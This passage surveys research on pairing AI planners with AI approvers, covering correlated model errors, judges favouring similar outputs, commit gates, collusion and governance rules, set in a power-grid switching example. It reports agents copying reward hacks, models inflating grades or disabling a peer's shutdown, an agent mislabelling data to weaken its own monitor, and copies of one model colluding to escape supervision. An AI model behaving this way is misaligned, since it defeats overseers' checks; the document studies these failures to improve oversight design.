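*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. The one run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 60% of the time on HELM and 42% on Hugging Face. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time on HELM and 13% on Hugging Face.

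Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM after adjustment for accuracy and other factors. Most of the shared error therefore remains when the approver comes from another company. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

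The 60% covers only questions that both models missed, so it is not an estimate of $b$. If an approver missed half of the questions that the planner missed, and chose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it would accept 30% of the planner's wrong answers. Kim and colleagues observed this effect when they used one model's answers to mark the others. The marking model gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated models less accurate than itself.

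### Whether stronger models err more alike

More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure called CAPA. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so CAPA removes the agreement that their accuracy would produce by chance:

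$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them. If they actually agree on 91%, CAPA is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every possible answer.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. On both benchmarks, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If the same holds for approvers, stronger models will lower $q$ but raise $b$. Fewer harmful actions may get through, because the planner also improves, but the approver will share a larger fraction of the planner's remaining mistakes.

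Mistakes in the tests' answer keys may explain part of this trend. As models get more questions right, these mistakes account for a larger share of their apparent errors, and good models are all marked wrong for giving the same answer. Goel and colleagues checked whether harder questions explained the trend, and found that models were only slightly more similar on them.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, also found shared errors among 67 models from 21 providers. On competition mathematics, all 67 failed the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), more than twice the share Chen predicted from the overlap between pairs of models. Comparing models two at a time can therefore understate how often a whole panel fails together. Some of the 17 failures probably come from faults in the answer key or the automatic grading, since the strongest models should find such problems easy.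 But Chen also found shared failures on programming tasks, which were graded by running the code.

Models' errors are also correlated on work without multiple-choice answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a 2026 study of forecasting, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), coding agents using 23 models wrote 48 programs to the same specification, and the programs had many failures in common.

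### Models judging their own kind

An approver may also overrate work that resembles its own. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers were correct. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjustment for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

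Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar problem in current models. Six models attempted real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, yet models preferred their own output to better human work. The comparison was with human work, so it doesn't show whether a model would also favour its own work over another model's. If models favour AI-written work in general, using another company's model as the approver won't solve the problem.

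The largest study of AI reviewing AI, *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026), found no clear sign that AI products are more lenient toward their own code. It examined 248,641 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), each written by an AI product and reviewed by at least one AI product. In 208,145 of them, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. The study compared how many comments four products left on their own code and on other products' code.

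| Reviewer | Average comments on its own product's code | Average comments on other products' code |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 2.35 | 1.49 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Devin | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Amazon Q | 8.08 | 4.94 |

Three of the four reviewers commented 58% to 65% more on their own product's code than on other code, whereas a lenient reviewer would be expected to comment less. But most of the difference came from a few changes with many comments, and the two groups of changes may differ in size, programming language and other ways. Comments also don't always identify defects, and one product may use several models. The study therefore can't show whether a model overlooks its own mistakes.

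Fornasiere and colleagues tested this more directly in a smaller experiment, described in MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026). They used one model that was fixated on Italian food and another that was fixated on military submarines. From each they built a checker that examines a model's internal activity for such quirks. Each checker tended to miss the fixation it had inherited but caught the other one. The fixations were artificial, but the result shows that a checker built from the planner's own model can inherit a blind spot.

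Research on AI control, which studies how to use agents that may be working against their operators, has generally found that review by a separate model reduces the deliberate harm an untrusted agent can do but doesn't eliminate it.

### Using another developer's model

How much a different model helps depends on how good it is. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents written by a Claude model. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Google's lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than the original model. Song also warns that some records of the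 same-model reviews can't be verified.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why lower correlation can have such a small effect. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Researchers tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between two models' acceptance of false claims was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If each model accepted 20% of false claims, that difference would lower the share both accepted from 9.8% to 8.2%. In the actual tests, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same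 family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type of classifier, the rate was slightly higher for models from different families. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so it is better to test particular pairs than to choose by family.

Adding weak models can make a group less accurate than its best member. When Tunctürk and colleagues had three models extract chemical hazard warnings, the best model made no errors in 90 runs, while a majority vote of all three made one. The difference is tiny, but under a majority rule two poor approvers can outvote a good one. Requiring every approver to agree avoids this but causes more false stops.

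Changing only the prompt probably makes a second check less independent than changing the model. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared which documents different models misclassified. In one task, errors overlapped most between runs of the same model with different prompts. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, made different mistakes from the newer models. The errors of a different type of program may therefore be more independent than those of another large model, provided the program can do the job.

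### Giving the approver different information

*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the best comparison of different models with different data. Planners proposed actions such as restarting a job or changing who has access to a system, often based on outdated records. Two checks had to approve each action. The first always used the same model and drew on the planner's source of data. The researchers varied the second and measured how many unsafe actions both checks approved.

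| Second check | Planner's data source | Independent data source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model as the first check | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

One check approved about 75% of the unsafe actions, and repeating it with the same model and data barely helped. In the formula, $b$ was about 0.74. Changing the data source lowered the miss rate by about 41 percentage points, compared with 11 for changing the model.

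Even the 11 points overstate the advantage of a different model. On the planner's data, the second model wrongly rejected 31% of legitimate actions, compared with 12% for the first, so it stopped more unsafe actions partly because it rejected more actions overall.

Independent data isn't always enough either. When every source was out of date, a different model with an independent source still approved 41.4% of unsafe actions. In a separate test on financial documents, independent data gave no benefit, because the approvers were too poor at the task to use it. All the models were small enough to run on a laptop, and stronger ones might make better use of good data.

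Still, the main result agrees with Xia's grid simulation, in which independent meter readings prevented most misses. It suggests that giving the tie switch's approver the clearance record matters more than which company made the model.

### Simulations, fixed rules and people

Simulators and sandbox trial runs don't share the planner's reasoning errors, and trial runs greatly reduced harm in tests by Wu and colleagues. But a simulator repeats any error in its data, as Grid-Agent's simulator would with the crew's line.

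Fixed rules avoid language models' misjudgements and can also take effect at the moment of execution. Zheng and colleagues tested this with changes to a real database on one computer, running 216 episodes for each design.

| Approval | Episodes with an unsafe change | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Two models, shared data | 9.3% | 48.6% |
| Two models, one with independent data | 5.6% | 40.7% |
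| Fixed rules covering some conditions | 13.0% | 81.0% |
| Fixed rules covering every condition | 0% | 81.0% |

The database checked the rules in the same step as each change, so no condition could alter in between. In 36 of the episodes, the researchers altered a condition after the models had finished checking. Every design that relied only on models then made the same 12 unsafe changes. The incomplete rules failed where they omitted a necessary condition, such as a valid approval. Fixed rules can therefore have blind spots too, but these come from the people who wrote the rules, and engineers can look for them by reading the rules.

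A person seems likely to have the most independent judgement. The low correlations among human forecasters fit that idea, though they compare people with one another, not with models. But in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, testers blocked only 5% of the commands that the model allowed (6 of 116), compared with 15% of those it blocked. People therefore helped least with the commands that the model missed, perhaps because those looked harmless to both.

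People also have to review the action. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-written pull requests in their data received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviews that did occur. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in AI projects, about 80% of code changes without signs of AI use received a review, compared with below 30% of changes from people running fleets of agents.

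Sending only doubtful cases to a person would leave more time for each. In simulations by Zheng and colleagues, one design used fixed rules followed by a model with independent data, and passed an action to a person when the rules could not check it. Unsafe actions resulted from 0.8% of proposals, but the person had to decide 56.2% of all proposals. The researchers assumed that the person never made a mistake.

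## Collusion between agents that are meant to check each other

Collusion is cooperation between agents that defeats the check, whether or not the agents agreed to it. An approver can make the same mistake as the planner without colluding. People use the word "collusion" for four different things, and each could lead to the tie switch closing beside the repair crew.

| Kind of collusion | How the tie gets closed | Does it need intent? |
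|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | The planner asks the approver to overlook the crew so that they can clear the overload, and the approver agrees | Yes, from both agents |
| Convergence without communication | The utility scores both agents on how fast overloads clear, and over many orders the approver learns to pass whatever the planner proposes | No, each agent only pursues its own score |
| Conduct copied from a peer | The log shows that another approver passed orders without reading the clearance record, so this one stops reading it too | No |
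| Deference | The approver sees the crew's clearance but assumes that the planner has already dealt with it | No |

The crew is in the same danger in all four cases, but only an explicit agreement leaves messages where an auditor could find one agent asking another to ignore a problem.

There is little direct evidence about deference. One of the three models that Jing told to seek approval before dangerous actions treated the bare request "please execute this" as authorization and never refused a dangerous operation. It wasn't reviewing another agent's proposal, so this is only suggestive. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) discusses a group of OpenAI agents that coordinated without permission during a test and attacked Hugging Face. One agent cited "peers doing it" in its reasoning as grounds for continuing. OpenAI believes that training agents to work as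 helpers under a coordinating agent played an important part in making them defer to others. If so, the same training may make a model a poor approver. None of those agents was an approver, though, and OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test.

### Vaid's experiments on copied cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest study of copied behavior among agents. It consists of 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models.

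Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An honest agent failed the test or reported it, while a cheating agent made its program produce the wrong answer that the test expected. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions. A program labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

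Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid didn't choose at random which of these agents saw a cheat, and some problems may have been easier to cheat on than others. A later experiment, which planted cheats in the record, gives a fairer comparison:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
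|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

GPT-5.6 Luna's 44% cheating rate shows that agents can start cheating without a bad example. The likely cause is a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. A utility might similarly lead a planner to cheat by telling it that the gate accepts any order that keeps voltages within limits.

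When Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels, nearly all copied it if the label said "accepted", and most still copied it if the label said "rejected". Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents learn from the record both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Every correct program failed the faulty test, so even a rejected cheat showed them code that passed.

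Only one of the 17 experiments gave an agent an approver's role. In that experiment, a reviewer using GPT-5.6 Luna, the same model as the workers, read each submission and decided whether to accept it. It accepted 1 of 172 cheats, so it neither colluded with the workers nor deferred to them. But 59 of the 172 workers that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. The study doesn't test whether an approver becomes lax after seeing other approvers accept cheats, the kind of copying that would endanger the repair crew.

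Warnings worked best before a cheat was accepted. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was recorded as accepted. This is another reason to have an approver raise objections to switching orders before they are executed, instead of relying on an auditor afterwards.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Each network had one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. On one problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Differences between tasks may explain part of that gap, because the spread depends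 heavily on the task: on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

Seeing a cheat accepted also affected agents' later work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. Replacing an agent between jobs may therefore remove most of a habit it picked up, even if the replacement uses the same model.

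The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only one of the six models not made by OpenAI, never cheated and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a cheat accepted. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. About 80% of Vaid's agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem. Agents may be less willing to copy a teammate that energizes a line with people on it, which is much worse than fitting code to a faulty test.

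A Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents shows that agents can object to cheating without being able to stop it. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents had solved 37 problems honestly when one of them found a way to get fake proofs past the automatic grader. The method spread through a shared library, and agents used it to get the remaining 34 problems marked as solved in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents audited the fakes, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

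A planner learns little of use from other agents' refused orders, and Vaid's results suggest that it may copy them. A utility could keep those orders in the auditor's log and prevent the planner from reading them, although Vaid didn't test whether hiding refused orders stops the copying.

### High prices without an instruction to collude

Economists have studied convergence without communication in markets, where sellers all profit if none undercuts the others. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents saw each other's prices but couldn't exchange messages.

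Prices settled above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions. Under the version that stressed profit, the two firms together earned almost as much as a single monopolist would. The version that mentioned selling more by undercutting the competitor led to lower prices. Some agents wrote warnings in their notes against starting a price war, and when the researchers planted such a warning in an agent's notes, that agent set higher prices. Fish and colleagues have since found similar results with GPT-5.2.

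Language-model bidders have also pushed up electricity prices in a simulation. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026) simulated ten solar-panel owners selling power to ten buyers. Buyers could also buy from the utility at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and sellers could sell to it at 10 cents, so theory predicted a price of 15 cents. With GPT-5 mini bidding for everyone, the price rose from about 14 to 18 cents over 100 rounds and hadn't levelled off. But this needn't be collusion. Even 18 cents was cheaper than the utility's price, so buyers kept paying, and each seller could see this and raise its own price independently.

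Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) used a better test in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*. They trained bidding programs, which weren't language models, for four generators on a simulated grid. In three cases with high prices, they then forced one generator to undercut the rest. In two of these, rivals temporarily lowered their bids, which made undercutting less profitable, and later raised them again, much as members of a cartel would punish a cheat. In the third case, rivals did not respond this way, and bottlenecks in the network probably caused the high price. When the researchers removed the programs' memory and had them optimize mainly for immediate profit, the punishment disappeared, though bids did not consistently fall.

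There is also evidence from a real market. Battery owners in Australia often let a software company's program calculate their bids. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, tested whether each battery acted as if it were maximising

$$\text{its owner's profit} + \lambda \times \text{rival owners' profit from batteries using the same software}$$

Independent competitors would have $\lambda = 0$. The estimate was close to 1 in the evening peak, but only where one provider handled more than about 30% of the battery capacity bidding near the market price. Batteries passed up profitable sales that would have reduced the earnings of rivals using the same software, which cost consumers an estimated $5.5 million a year. A regulator who counted owners would have found several competitors, although they were in effect one decision-maker. An operator who counts agents may make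 the same mistake when the planner and the approver are the same model.

Unlike sellers, who all benefit from high prices, a planner and an approver share an interest in approvals only if the operator gives them one. A utility should therefore judge its approver on the harmful orders it allows and the legitimate ones it blocks, not on how quickly overloads clear. Resetting the approver's memory before each order would also prevent it from rewarding or punishing the planner for earlier behaviour.

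### Models that protect other models

An approver might also be lenient because a refusal would harm the planner. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models jobs such as grading another agent's work, where a low grade would get that agent shut down. All eight sometimes protected the other agent without being asked, for instance by inflating its grade or disabling the shutdown. They did so more often, in up to 99% of trials, when the records described the other agent as cooperative.

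*Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the experiment with five of the models and found the same pattern, although the rates for one model differed by more than 20 percentage points. It also tested four models with a human employee facing dismissal in place of the agent facing shutdown. They protected the person about as much as they had protected the agent, so they seem reluctant to harm a colleague, human or AI, rather than loyal to other AI systems.

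The wording of a test can strongly affect such results. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes Google DeepMind research that traced earlier findings that models resisted their own shutdown largely to prompts that stressed the assigned goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer preservation work, told Fortune that the prompts in her study didn't mention protecting the other agent. A utility can reduce the risk with little effort by not telling the approver what a refusal would mean for the planner or how well the two have worked together.

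Models may protect themselves more than they protect others. In *SurvAIval* (2026), an agent labelled conversations to train a deception detector. It mislabelled deceptive conversations 21% of the time when the detector would monitor the agent, and 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. An approver therefore shouldn't rule on changes to its own monitoring. If the approver is a copy of the planner, changes to the planner's monitoring may affect the approver too.

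### The argument about copies of one model

Suppose that the planner secretly wants to escape supervision, and that the approver is a copy of the same model. The argument that dividing their duties gives no protection has four premises:

1. The model has an aim that conflicts with the operator's and acts on it when it can.
2. Every copy has this aim, whatever its role.
3. The approver can recognise a proposal that serves the aim.
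4. The approver's consent is enough for the action to go ahead.

If all four premises are true, the approver allows the harmful action even if the two copies never communicate. Adding ten more copies as approvers doesn't change the outcome, because each has the same reason to approve. The argument is valid, so any objection has to dispute a premise.

**A model may have an aim of its own.** The tests of peer preservation show that models can pursue goals nobody gave them, but they don't show that any current model pursues a lasting aim across all its work. Anderson argues that models can fail together without a lasting aim, because many copies that read the same harmful material may all go wrong at the same time. Giving the approver different information from the planner helps, because an approver that never reads the planner's tickets and messages can't be led astray by them.

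Copies of the same model don't always cooperate. In an Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes, Claude agents assigned to convert a shared program into different programming languages tried to sabotage and shut down one another. Vaid's reviewer also rejected nearly all the cheats written by its own model. So separate instructions can set copies against each other, but neither experiment involved a hidden aim that the copies shared, and such an aim might override their instructions. Separate incentives would be more convincing if they applied during training, because an approver trained with rewards for catching bad proposals would no longer be an exact copy of the proposer.

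Anderson recommends monitoring with a model from another company, which weakens this premise further. But models with different aims might still gain by cooperating against the operator. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that groups of sellers using different models were not always less prone to collude than groups using the same model.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that cooperation among capable AI systems isn't inevitable. It is harder when there are many parties with different histories and goals, they can communicate only through narrow channels, they make one-off decisions, and a single refusal is enough to defeat the plan. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which reprints the argument with later comments, adds that designers have practical reasons to build systems this way. Two copies of a model that share a chat through a long shift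 meet only the last condition. Drexler was also writing about systems that answer questions, and one-off decisions are harder to arrange for agents that operate the same grid every day.

**The approver can recognise a useful proposal.** An approver that sees only a switching order and the clearance record may not know how the order fits into a longer plan. This makes it harder for a copy of the proposing agent to help with the plan, but the purpose of some proposals, such as one to switch off the log, is obvious without context. Withholding information also makes honest mistakes harder to catch, as shown by the tests in which Claude Code's approver did not see tool results.

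Preventing agents in different roles from exchanging free-form messages, for instance by allowing only typed requests like Jing's, helps prevent agreements and persuasion between them. In the 2025 auction study, sellers colluded significantly more when they could talk in ordinary language. But the pricing agents in Fish and colleagues' study kept prices high without any messages, and copies of the same model that recognise the same opportunity wouldn't need messages to collude either.

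Collusion between an agent and its approver works only if the approver's consent is enough to authorize the action. A utility can prevent this by also requiring approval from something that isn't an AI model. A rule-based gate like Jing's applies the same rules whichever model proposed the action, so a gate that refuses to close the tie while a crew is at work will refuse however many copies of a model approve closing it. For any action that could kill someone, a utility should count all copies of one model as a single party and require consent from something else as well.

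But if a utility let another copy of the model update the clearance record when crews start and finish work, the model would also control the gate's decision.

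## What governments and standards ask for

The main rules on separating duties were written for people, so a utility decides for itself whether to count all copies of one model as a single party. Governments have only begun to advise on dividing duties among agents. The most detailed advice is in guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies published on 1 May 2026.

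### Roles and approval

The agencies tell developers to "codify separation of duties" by defining roles such as orchestrator, reader and actuator. They don't explain the names, but presumably the orchestrator plans and hands out work, the reader gathers information and the actuator makes changes. Separating the reader from the actuator is useful because the reader is the agent most exposed to an instruction planted in a maintenance ticket, and it then can't operate a switch. However, none of the three is an approver, so dividing the work this way doesn't by itself separate duties.

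Another recommendation on the same list is that several agents should approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person should also approve those with high stakes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners leave each organisation to classify its actions by likely impact and by whether they can be reversed. They want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when a person must approve. This avoids relying on an agent's own judgement about when to ask, which varied widely in Jing's tests.

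The agencies also want agents to get a person's approval before deleting logs. In one of their scenarios, a company gives an agent broad access so that it can install software updates. An insider with no special privileges asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both.

Approval by several agents is the weak point, because the agencies don't require the approvers to use different models or data. Three copies of one AI model could all consult the outdated network model, agree to close the tie beside the repair crew, and still satisfy the agencies' wording. Repeated checks of that kind barely helped in the tests by Zheng and colleagues. Elsewhere, the agencies recommend confirming critical outputs against multiple sources. A utility should apply that advice to the approvers too, and give at least one of them the crew's clearance record.

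### Low-risk tasks and high-stakes actions

The same guidance says that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", so it seems odd that it also describes how agents should get approval for high-stakes actions.

The two can be compatible, because a low-risk task sometimes leads to a high-stakes action. An agent tidying old files, for example, may reach a step that involves deleting a critical record. The agencies want to ensure that agents approved for low-risk work "cannot autonomously progress into higher-risk activities". The word "autonomously" would still allow the agent to take such a step once someone has approved it.

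Timing may also explain it. The agencies advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks, extend an agent's access in phases, and stay cautious until standards and testing methods mature. They address their advice on approval to developers and vendors, whose customers may later use the products more ambitiously.

A task should not count as low-risk just because it requires approval. Otherwise, a company could hand any task to agents by adding approvers, and the limit would have no effect.

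The agent on the north feeder falls outside that limit because its job is to close ties, and one wrong closure can kill someone. Under a literal reading of the guidance, the utility should not deploy this agent yet, even with a person approving every order. The May guidance mainly covers office and business systems. For plant equipment, it refers readers to the December 2025 guidance, which also cautions against letting AI control equipment without a person involved.

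### Who answers for a divided decision

The agencies say that dividing roles among agents can make errors hard to trace. In their example, several agents together approve a payment or update a record, and the result is wrong. Because planning, retrieval and execution agents each make a small part of the decision and the logs are scattered, nobody can tell which agent or design choice caused the error. This makes it hard to explain the outcome or hold anyone responsible.

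The same thing could happen at the tie switch. Suppose a retrieval agent fetches yesterday's network model, the planner writes an order from it, the approver checks the order against the same model, and the executor sends the command. A crew member is injured even though every agent did what its role required. If a single integrated agent had done all four steps, investigators would at least know which agent to examine.

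The agencies first recommend giving each agent a separate identity, so that every log entry points to one agent. The log then shows whose credentials were used, but not who controlled the agent. In another scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and inherits the agent's wide access. Payments then go out under the agent's trusted identity, and the log looks normal.

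Standards for these identities are also unfinished. In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on how identity standards should apply to agents (Smith, 2026, *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls*). It followed in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the problem came up repeatedly at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. One session dealt with tracing what people and agents delegate to one another.

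A unified log of everything the agents exchange would help more. In the tie-switch case, it would show that the retrieval agent supplied an old model and that no agent opened the clearance record. But the agencies warn that such logs can be huge and repetitive. They also warn that an agent may act differently when given the same prompt, so investigators can't count on reproducing the error. The log also has to be complete, and Jing's was incomplete at first.

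The last remedy is to assign responsibility in advance. The agencies want organisations to define legal accountability and "risk ownership" for their agents, though they don't say that the owner must be a named person. A named person is better than a department, provided that person can suspend the agents, because otherwise they take the blame without having any control. But an owner who could change every agent's permissions alone could also complete any action alone, much as Rita Crundwell could in Dixon. Changes to permissions therefore still need a second person's approval, even if one person is accountable for the outcome.

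With these remedies in place, dividing roles probably makes it easier to find out what happened. The planner has to submit a proposal and the approver has to return a verdict, whereas a single agent doing both jobs needn't produce either record. Its own explanation afterwards is poor evidence, as Replit's customer discovered. The objection is stronger about blame. If every agent worked as designed, the log won't show an agent at fault, and the fault lies with the people who chose the design. Naming an owner settles who has to answer for that fault, but doesn't establish who made the mistake.

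### Whether an agent may be the second party

Existing rules differ in whether they would let an agent take the place of one of two people.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Could an agent be the second party? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 guidance | Nobody, since it is advice | Yes at moderate stakes. At high stakes a person must also approve |
| NIST SP 800-53, control AC-5 | US federal agencies | Unclear |
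| IEC 62443-3-3, dual approval | Companies whose customers or regulators demand it | The text doesn't rule it out |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Users of remote biometric identification | No |
| North American grid reliability standards | Operators of the high-voltage grid | They don't require a second approver |

NIST SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), is a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies, including the Bonneville Power Administration, must apply to their own systems. NIST selects AC-5, the control on separation of duties, for systems where a failure would do moderate or serious harm. The control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-5 Separation Of Duties*, requires an organisation to document the "duties of individuals requiring separation" and to set access permissions that support the separation. The catalogue's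 August 2025 update did not change that requirement.

"Individuals" suggests people, but the explanation attached to AC-5 refers to "different individuals or roles", so an agency could argue that a planning agent and an approving agent are two roles. The stated aim is to reduce malicious activity "without collusion", so the control protects against one bad party acting alone and offers little against two copies of a model that share an aim. The catalogue has a stricter control, AC-3(2), which requires two authorized individuals to approve an action, but NIST doesn't include it in any of its standard selections.

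NIST may settle the question in its "overlays", which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of system. Most of those who answered NIST's request for views on securing agents wanted it to extend its existing frameworks in this way, according to a summary by the Technology Policy Institute (2026). NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists one planned overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. (The project's name changed in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

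NIST had aimed to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. By October 2026 the project page offered only an outline from January, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), which covers predictive AI, not agents. The outline assumes that an organisation has already adopted the moderate selection of controls, which includes AC-5, the control on separation of duties. The overlay for groups of agents is therefore the obvious place to say whether two agents count as two parties.

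IEC 62443-3-3 is an international standard that sets security requirements for industrial control systems. Its 2013 edition requires a system to support dual approval for actions that could seriously affect the industrial process, such as changing a critical setting. This requirement applies only at the highest of four security levels. It covers only what the system can do, so a plant could buy a compliant system and never turn on dual approval. The standard also advises against dual approval where safety depends on an immediate response, as in an emergency shutdown.

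The dual-approval requirement doesn't require both approvers to be people. A neighbouring requirement extends access control from human users to software and devices, so a plant could plausibly register an agent as one approver. Whether this would add any protection depends on the agent's model and data, which the dual-approval requirement doesn't address.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the clearest two-person rule of the group. It covers systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. These must be "natural persons", which excludes an agent, and checking "separately" requires the independence that nurses in Sydney nearly always left out. EU or national law can waive the rule for police, border and asylum work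 where it would be disproportionate.

The rule doesn't extend to infrastructure. The Act does classify AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. Article 14 then requires that people be able to oversee, override and stop the system, but one person is enough. Article 14 might not even apply to an agent that operates switches, because the Act's preamble describes safety components as things that protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. The Act's formal definition is wider and includes components whose failure endangers people, so a utility would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading.

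The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. One of them, PER-003, requires control rooms to staff their real-time positions with certified operators, and an AI agent can't be certified. But NERC's operating standards don't require anyone else to approve a certified operator's switching command. In many control rooms, a second engineer checks the command because the utility's own procedures require it.

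Two of the standards give a second person a chance to object. Under COM-002, someone who receives a spoken instruction repeats it back, and the operator confirms or corrects it. Under TOP-001, a company that receives an instruction from a transmission operator must comply unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. The repeat-back rule covers conversations between people, so an agent that sends a command straight to the switch skips that check without violating the standard.

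### New York's inquiry and Carnegie's warning

Feeders like the two in the tie-switch example mostly carry voltages too low for NERC's standards to cover, so U.S. states largely regulate them. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities on 17 September 2026 to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and to disclose their policies and procedures. The commission will judge those procedures against "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks". Utilities will then report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

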